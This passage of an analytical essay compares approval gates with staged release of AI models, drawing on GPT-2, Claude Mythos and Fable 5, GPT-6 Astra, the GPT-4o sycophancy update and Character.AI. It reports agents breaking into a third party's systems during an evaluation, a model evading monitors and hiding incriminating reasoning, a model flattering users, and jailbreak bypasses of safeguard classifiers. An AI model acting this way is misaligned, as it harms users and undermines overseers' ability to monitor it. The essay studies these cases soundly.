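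The framework is looser than the comparison with aircraft implies. A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until the aviation authority has certified it. Under Anthropic's main option, the developer publishes a risk report at least every six months and an evaluator reviews it. If the agency finds a violation, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that the company's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, it could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The developer would not need the agency's approval before releasing a new model, so much of the burden would stay with the people trying to stop a release. Anthropic calls these provisions options and says that governments could begin with a lighter version. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic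 also had a stake in the outcome, having just filed a draft for a stock market listing.

Aviation-style audits by licensed testers would settle who checks an AI model and how often, but they would not supply the missing endpoints either, so someone would still have to decide what counts as a pass. Inspectors know what to look for in an aircraft because investigators have spent decades finding out why aircraft crash. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argues that regulators can approve medical software in advance, even when it has many uses, because experts agree on how it could hurt someone, but that they do not yet agree on how general-purpose AI models could.

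### Harms outside the gate

Adult mode would have passed all four of Amodei's tests because it had nothing to do with pathogens, hacking, loss of control or automated research. OpenAI's framework is similarly narrow, and became narrower in 2025, when the company removed persuasion from it and left that risk to other processes.

There are good reasons to keep such a requirement narrow. A government that can block any product it considers harmful can also block products it dislikes, and Amodei wants to limit the power to his four risks partly to prevent political favouritism. Testers are also scarce, so severe and irreversible harms should come first. But a narrow requirement will not cover a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions or gives a thousand people slightly bad medical advice.

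Wasil and colleagues would cover more kinds of harm, and their examples include limits for misinformation and discrimination. Bengio and colleagues treat mental health and consumer protection as a separate area, where they want broad screening for unknown risks before release and monitoring to identify vulnerable users afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute would add a second checkpoint, run by existing regulators, when someone turns a model into a product for a particular use. A medical regulator could then examine a chatbot that offers diagnoses, but there is no obvious regulator for a companion app for lonely adults.

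## The case for releasing in stages

A companion app for lonely adults shows why someone might reject both rules. Its developer cannot test six months of nightly chats before release. If it releases the app to everyone and watches sales, it may learn only that people who are becoming dependent keep paying. The case for staged release is that the developer should start with few users, look for harm, and let more people in as the evidence improves.

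### GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could continue text in a plausible style, in stages. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, so in February it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

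Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone. It found some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

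The Cornell scores were useful because they directly informed the next decision. They showed that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's, which OpenAI said made it more inclined to publish the full model. The absence of known misuse was much weaker evidence. OpenAI had published the weights at every stage, so people could run GPT-2 on their own computers, where the company could not monitor them, and spammers don't disclose their methods. If OpenAI had found misuse, it could have withheld the next version but could not have recalled the last one.

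### Iterative deployment

OpenAI now cites GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in one sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems. On that view, a developer could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one.

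OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Releasing each system shows the company how people misuse it, gives society time to adjust, and lets people benefit in the meantime. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might give only trusted users access, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

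Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees with iterative deployment for current models, given proper precautions, but he challenges three assumptions behind it. He thinks OpenAI assumes that AI will remain a tool under human direction, whereas he expects competition to remove people from decision-making as soon as they stop being useful. He also thinks it assumes that property, basic rights and access to necessities like clean water will survive the transition, leaving a recognisable society that can adjust. Finally, he doubts that progress will stay smooth. A new model could make existing precautions useless just as it became capable enough for their failure to be a disaster.

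Mowshowitz also reads the history of GPT-2 differently. In 2019 nobody knew what would happen if OpenAI published the full model. Nothing happened, but he points out that we know this only in hindsight, and that the purpose of releasing in stages was to find out while OpenAI could still switch the model off. This overstates OpenAI's control, since it could not switch off the versions it had already published. But he is right that a harmless result doesn't make the caution foolish.

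The objection about sudden jumps is a stronger argument against relying on lessons from earlier models than against gradually widening access to a single model. If a new model is unlike its predecessor, a developer has more reason to release it to a handful of users first. Staging fails only if the jump is so large that even a handful of users is too many. Mowshowitz adds that iterative deployment works well only when the developer also uses it to learn when to stop. A developer that accepts this should write down, before the first stage, what result would make it stop.

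### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Amodei recalled in a post that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 (Constantin, 2026). According to Nolan (2026), the company feared that Claude Mythos Preview would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, so on 7 April it gave the model to organisations that would have to defend against them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and says that over 40 other organisations got access. All were to find and fix flaws in important software before criminals had an equally good model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

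By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating.

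During the restricted stage, open-source maintainers also struggled to keep up with repairs. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to them, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. If everyone had received the model in April, attackers could have used it to find the same flaws before maintainers patched them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic answers that publishing an unpatched flaw would put users at risk, and that the industry customarily waits 90 days. That is a good reason for a delay, but outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust during those 90 days.

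On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where an attack on their software could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer.

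Seven days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at the company, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but readers could not have known this from that day's announcement.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners on the same day. The two differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check each request to Fable 5. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests.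 It also began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers', for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

Glasswing could not show whether these classifiers would stop a criminal, because its members were vetted companies securing their own code. That evidence had to come from people trying to bypass them. Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing and found no "universal jailbreak", a technique that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period, and Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can rule out such techniques, and that it only needed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

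Within three days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of the safeguards. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass produced only routine security work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

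This episode is decent evidence for releasing in stages on servers the developer controls. Anthropic was able to withdraw the model, change its safeguards and bring it back, none of which would have been possible with open weights. The episode is weaker evidence for Anthropic's particular stages, because two months of restricted access had not exposed the bypass.

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious rollout may have been justified, but argues that Anthropic's safety decisions tend to help its business. The 30 days of stored data could become valuable for training, although Anthropic says it won't use them that way. The company also launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model less effective for people building rival language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After reversing the policy, it told users whenever the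 older model took over. Hidden changes are a particular problem in a staged release because it depends on users reporting faults, and they can't usefully report one that the developer may have introduced on purpose.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had decided that the model did. In one test, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser. The model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what changed before release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and added monitoring that could stop the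 model if it seemed to exceed its instructions.

Another reason for that monitoring was that the company's own agents had broken into a third party's systems during an internal evaluation in July. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

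On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited group of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so that they could fix vulnerabilities.

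OpenAI held back the strongest cyber functions for longer, planning to give them first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Daybreak Blue as a tier for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this group as well as a safety one. Fortune (2026) reports that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so some of the defenders were also customers it hoped to win.

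Only part of this was staged release in the strict sense, where each step depends on the results of the last. OpenAI announced on the same day that the first organisations would get access and that paying users would follow a few days later. It could have stopped if something had gone badly wrong, but a few days is little time to learn anything. The cyber functions are a better example, because OpenAI set no date for widening access to them.

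Most of what OpenAI had learned by then came from tests and from its own use of the model. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Fewer flags are evidence of less misbehaviour only if the monitors catch about the same share of it in Astra as in Sol.

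### How large a stage should be

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that *n* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In 50,000 uses, roughly the size of OpenAI's simulation with Astra, a 1-in-10,000 fault has about a 99% chance of appearing, and a 1-in-1,000,000 fault about 5%. A developer would need about 3 million uses for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. A popular chatbot could have that many uses in a day, so a fault that a small stage almost always misses can appear soon after general release.

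Someone also has to notice the fault. If people notice and report only a fraction *d* of the cases, the chance that the developer hears of at least one is

1 − (1 − *dp*)^*n*

When *d* is 1 in 100, the developer has only a 5% chance of learning about the 1-in-10,000 fault, even though it was almost certain to appear. On average, the fault will have happened 100 times by the first report. Users notice a crash nearly every time, but slightly wrong medical advice may go unreported for years. Raising *d* by interviewing early users, or by reading a sample of conversations with their permission, can be cheaper than recruiting a hundred times as many people.

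The same arithmetic limits how fast access should grow. As in safety testing, *n* clean uses leave room for a fault rate of up to about 3/*n*, even if the developer notices every fault. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses, it should be prepared for as many as

(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k*

faults on average. Doubling access risks about 6, and multiplying it by ten risks about 30, however large the previous stage was. Thirty bad recipes are tolerable. If the fault is that the model helps someone make a pathogen, even one is too many. Staging cannot replace an evidence gate for harm of that kind, because it finds faults by letting them happen.

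### Whether learning favours speed

Economists have asked a similar question about whole economies, and two of their models support opposite policies. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a more productive technology that might cause a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. People grow more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage grows with productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because adopting it too early risks more damage.

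*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harm from real use, because they learn much less by waiting and early use reveals problems sooner. The argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they discover the harm.

The disagreement comes down to whether information about harm arrives with time or with use. A two-year example with invented numbers, much simpler than either model, shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a year of full use would bring $10 million of benefit, and a 20% chance that it would do $50 million of harm. On average, a year of full use loses

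0.2 × $50 million − 0.8 × $10 million = $2 million

In one case, we learn at the end of the first year whether the product is safe, no matter what anyone does. In the other, we learn this only if at least 10% of people have used it. In the second year, everyone uses the product if it has proved safe. The table shows the average result over both years, in millions of dollars.

| First year | Learning with time | Learning only from use | Learning only from use, and users can't stop |
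|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% use it | 7.8 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Everyone uses it | 6.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 |

If the harm will become clear with time even if nobody uses the product, everyone should wait. But if only use reveals the harm, waiting doesn't help, because the product will look like just as bad a bet a year later. A pilot is still better than full release in that case, because 10% of people are enough to show whether the product is harmful. Full release could be better only if the harm were too rare for a pilot to detect and mild enough to tolerate until wider use revealed it.

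AI developers learn both from research before release and from how people use their products. Anthropic spent the months before Fable 5's release building and attacking its classifiers, which did not require public access to the model. The developer of a companion app, however, has to learn about users' attachment from their use of the app. A developer should therefore start with the research that needs no users, then recruit about as many users as it needs to answer the remaining questions.

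### The people who go first

One objection is that releasing in stages makes early users test subjects. It does, but every product has first users, and a developer that skips the stages experiments on everyone at once. The objection is stronger against how companies often choose and treat early users. The Glasswing partners knew they were using a powerful, unfinished model, had security staff, and stood to gain from finding flaws before attackers did. A user assigned to a new chatbot personality in an A/B test may not know about the test. Developers that want to learn from early users' bad experiences should tell those users they are in an early stage, let them leave easily, and watch more closely for harm than they will after general release. These measures don't protect people who never use the product but might be harmed by those who do, and who can't opt out.

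The objection that early users may not resemble later ones is harder to answer. The arithmetic holds only if the fault is as common among later users as among earlier ones. Anthropic required Glasswing members to meet its security standards, which is a sensible way to protect the model but makes the members poor stand-ins for the public. Even 10 million uses by them could reveal little about how a fraudster or a frightened teenager would use it. Similarly, 50,000 uses by 50 companies are less informative than 50,000 uses by different people, because each company tends to repeat the same few tasks.

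A developer can deal with part of this by making a later stage a random sample of the people it expects to serve. If 5% of them are teenagers, a random 10,000 will include about 500, and the developer can learn from their experience. Random sampling works badly for detecting misuse by attackers. If 1 user in 100,000 is a capable attacker, a random 10,000 users have only about a 10% chance of including one, and that person can wait for general release before trying anything. Hired red-teamers are therefore better early users than customers for testing misuse, and a first stage in which no misuse is seen is hardly evidence that the product is safe from attackers.

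## What demand shows about harm to users

Strong demand doesn't rule out harm to users, because people may like the behavior that harms them. In April 2025, OpenAI tried a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. They liked it, and OpenAI released it to everyone, but withdrew it within days because it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. Harm to ordinary users should still be easier to spot than misuse by attackers, since people who suffer from a product have reason to complain or stop using it, which a developer can watch for.

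### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and the company scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

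The tests before release mostly looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not built a release test for it. It released the model because users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

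The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up when deciding whether the model was better. Usage figures don't distinguish enjoyment from compulsion. Suppose an update makes 9,900 of 10,000 test users chat slightly more because they enjoy it, and the other 100 chat twice as much because they can't stop. Both groups raise average usage, so the test records an improvement.

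OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every chat. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users' complaints about the update and a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and ChatGPT provided them. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine".

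Users did expose the fault, and much faster than most product defects are discovered. But the people who complained were those who recognized the flattery. The tester who pretended to have an eating disorder knew what was wrong with the reply, while someone who really had one might have been grateful for it.

OpenAI published two accounts of what it would do differently. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In the second, on 2 May, OpenAI went further and said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was qualitative. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes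 try out models on volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of small updates.

The promise to block launches in effect makes release depend on evidence about a model's personality, which OpenAI had not required before. The first account's remedies are weaker because long-term satisfaction still measures only whether users are pleased, and users who can choose a personality may choose one that flatters them.

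Demand for GPT-4o outlasted the episode. The petition to keep the model was part of a wider protest when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still several hundred thousand people. The protesters were not defending the April update, which had lasted only a few days, so their protests don't prove that they wanted to be flattered. The protests do show strong attachment, but people could have signed the petition whether the model was good or bad for them.

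### Rating the flatterer higher

Experiments can measure how a product affects people separately from whether they like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (2026) adds a third, for a total of 2,405.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, and the rest read one that gave Reddit's verdict in the same style. In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the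 person's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

The table compares the average ratings of people who got the flattering replies with those of people who got the critical ones.

| Effect of flattering replies | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
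| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Flattering replies can therefore also harm the other person, who may never have used a chatbot and is less likely to get an apology.

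A company choosing between models with an A/B test of ratings and return visits would have picked the flattering one in both experiments. Participants did not seem to know they were being flattered, since they mentioned the chatbot's objectivity about as often whether or not it had agreed with them. In the third experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much, so labelling the source would probably not protect them.

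These results are weaker evidence of harm than they first appear. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the 10% gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so a person who felt more in the right after a chat may have been correct. The researchers also measured intentions straight after a single conversation, and didn't check later whether people had made up with the other person or gone back to the chatbot.

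The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. But the 9% difference in quality ratings makes flattery's commercial advantage look less certain than they suggest, since the rival chatbot was instructed to call people's behaviour "morally unacceptable". A tactful model that disagreed only when it had reason to might lose very little in the ratings. Commercial models are still far from that. When the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

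### Wishing that nobody had it

People can also keep using a product that they know makes them worse off. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked users how much someone would have to pay them to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. Anyone who exaggerated risked missing an offer they wanted.

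The researchers then asked the same question, but had students assume that other participants at their university would also be asked to quit. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate their accounts. These are the average answers from current users.

| For four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
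| Quitting while others stay | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| Quitting when others are asked to quit too | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual way to measure what consumers gain from a free product is the first row, and it misses the trap because it compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, set out the problem formally. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value to a person of using the product when a share *X* of other people use it, let *u*(0, *X*) be the value of staying out, and count a world without the product as zero. The usual measure for a free product is

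*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

but what the user gains from the product's existence is only *u*(1, *X*). The two are equal if staying out costs nothing, which is a fair assumption for a toaster. For the average TikTok user, the first is $55 and the second is −$24, so

*u*(0, *X*) = −$24 − $55 = −$79

Compared with being on a campus without TikTok, a student who uses the app is $24 worse off, and she would be $79 worse off if she were the only one to leave. She therefore stays, and a company that looks only at her choice records the $55 difference as a benefit. Among Instagram users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

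The dollar figures are less certain than they look. In the 2023 version, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Many of the Instagram users who refused did not want to be offline while their friends were on, so the sample may lack the keenest users. The collective switch-off required two-thirds of a university's students to join, and Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45%. The students' answers also weren't always consistent. In the published figures, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's existence, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. Some of the researchers have also founded a company that arranges group breaks from social media. However, the same method gave a large positive value for map apps, so it does not produce a negative value for every popular product.

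The result applies more to an AI product the more that other people's use of it hurts those who don't use it. This probably doesn't happen with a companion app that someone uses alone, because the user gains nothing if strangers give theirs up. It may well happen with AI used for homework and job applications. If ten people applying for one job each pay $20 for AI-written cover letters, they spend $200 in total and there is still only one job. Each of them has a good reason to pay, because the other nine are paying.

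A developer could find out by surveying users during a pilot, asking what they would want in return for giving up the product alone and what they would want if everyone gave it up. The results might be unfavorable to the product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in this position can raise demand by making life worse for people who stay out, citing TikTok's hiding of comments from anyone without an account. An increase in sign-ups would then be a sign that the product had become worse.

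### Character.AI

Children raise a harder problem, because they may not recognise harm and may not be the ones who decide what to do about it. Character.AI's app for chatting with invented characters became popular with teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had died by suicide that February after months of intense use. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it, and that the company had failed to protect him when he wrote about killing himself. Other families later brought similar suits.

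The company said it was heartbroken and took safety seriously. It added notices that directed users to a suicide helpline, and built a separate, more restricted model for under-18s. In court it argued that the First Amendment protected the chats. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, without deciding whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has found that the app caused her son's death.

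Usage data could not have shown whether Character.AI was harming teenagers. Either a child who had become dependent on the app or one who loved making up stories would be likely to chat for hours every day. Teenagers also did not leave the app after the lawsuits in numbers that forced the company to act. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s the following month, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The company said under-18s were fewer than 10% of its users, though that figure relied on the ages people gave. A single death, however terrible, also can't show whether the app does teenagers more harm than good on average. Showing that would require comparing teenagers who used the app with similar teenagers who didn't.

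### When users do react

Customers do care about safety. In late 2015 health officials linked an *E. coli* outbreak to the American restaurant chain Chipotle, and that December sales at its established restaurants were 30% lower than a year before. Customers also pay for protection when they understand the threat, which is why OpenAI could expect defensive cybersecurity to become an important source of revenue.

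Chipotle's customers could not see the bacteria, though, and stayed away because investigators had traced the illness to the restaurants and told the public. People fell ill within days of eating there, which made the link much easier to find. A chatbot that made people slightly more isolated over two years would leave investigators far less evidence.

Demand is a quick signal of harm when the harm comes soon after use, is visible to users, and falls on them. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer may cancel that afternoon. A lawyer finds out about invented legal citations almost as fast once a judge looks them up. But users may not notice flattery, dependence often builds up slowly, and a race to use AI for job applications can leave users unable to quit even when they see the harm at once and bear it themselves.

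### Measuring the harm that users miss

To find those harms, a developer would have to measure something other than its product's popularity. It could recruit adult volunteers, assign them at random to the current model or a less flattering one, and follow them for six months. Current models already flatter people, so the study wouldn't have to give anyone a worse version than the one on sale. The developer would ask volunteers about loneliness, sleep and quarrels and, with their permission, also ask a friend or partner, who may notice a change before the user does. It would also have to keep following people who stopped using the chatbot, or it would miss those who left because of the harm.

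The number of volunteers depends mostly on how rare the harm is. If a fraction *p*₁ of people develop severe distress with one model and *p*₂ with the other, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 1.5% from 1%, that is about 7,700 people in each group. To tell 0.15% from 0.1%, it is about 78,000. Few university laboratories could run the larger study, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and companies already run A/B tests on this scale to choose between designs.

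At the end, the developer could show participants how both models would have answered some of their own questions and ask again which they preferred. If most people still chose the flattering model after seeing how it had affected their friendships, their preference would deserve more respect than a thumbs-up does. Cheng and colleagues suspect that many would change their minds, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

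## How well tests before release predict what happens after

A six-month trial with 15,000 volunteers can detect a harm that affects about one person in a hundred. Developers also need to find much rarer faults, and they usually want to find them before anyone outside the company has used the product. They can run many tests, but passing every one rules out less than people tend to think.

The 3/*n* bound for *n* independent tests without a failure is the failure rate *p* that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

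(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail in 3 uses out of 10,000, or 300,000 in a billion. Popular products reach a billion uses quickly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the research for governments, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

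Doctors have used the same rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can say only that the risk of death is probably below 6%.

The bound is a worst case, and a developer often knows something about a product before the first test. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for using that knowledge and warn that bounds that look cautious can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a developer must choose between two models. The first has passed all of its 1,000 tests, and the second has failed 5 out of 10,000. The upper bound is 30 failures in 10,000 for the first model and about 10.5 for the second, so a developer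 who goes by the bound picks the second, even though it is known to fail. If the first model is a slight revision of one that failed once in a million uses, that choice is probably a mistake. But such knowledge is much less useful when a new model differs a lot from its predecessors.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the American research institute RAND. In the United States, 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that people drive. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them without a death for

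3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, though it would not show that the cars were worse than human drivers. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe 96 deaths. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

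Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of test-driving could be enough to judge the injury rate. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. Measuring the cars' safety takes longer as they become safer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide the evidence of safety needed before release. They say developers need other methods, and regulators need rules that can change as evidence comes in.

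A chatbot developer can run a million test conversations without the vehicles or years of driving that a carmaker would need. But the 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and they seldom are.

### Why more tests may not help

OpenAI publishes its models' scores on what it calls Challenging Prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from inside the company, compares those scores with what the models later did in ChatGPT. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any of the extremism prompts, but the rate of extremist content in real conversations rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the sexual content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate of such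 content in real conversations rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

Requests that broke an old model are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed it, but they are a poor sample of what people will ask the new one. Running ten times as many of them would measure the failure rate on those requests more precisely, but it would not give a better estimate of how often the new model will fail after release.

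A test can also measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues call this difference between performance on tests and in real use an "evaluation gap".

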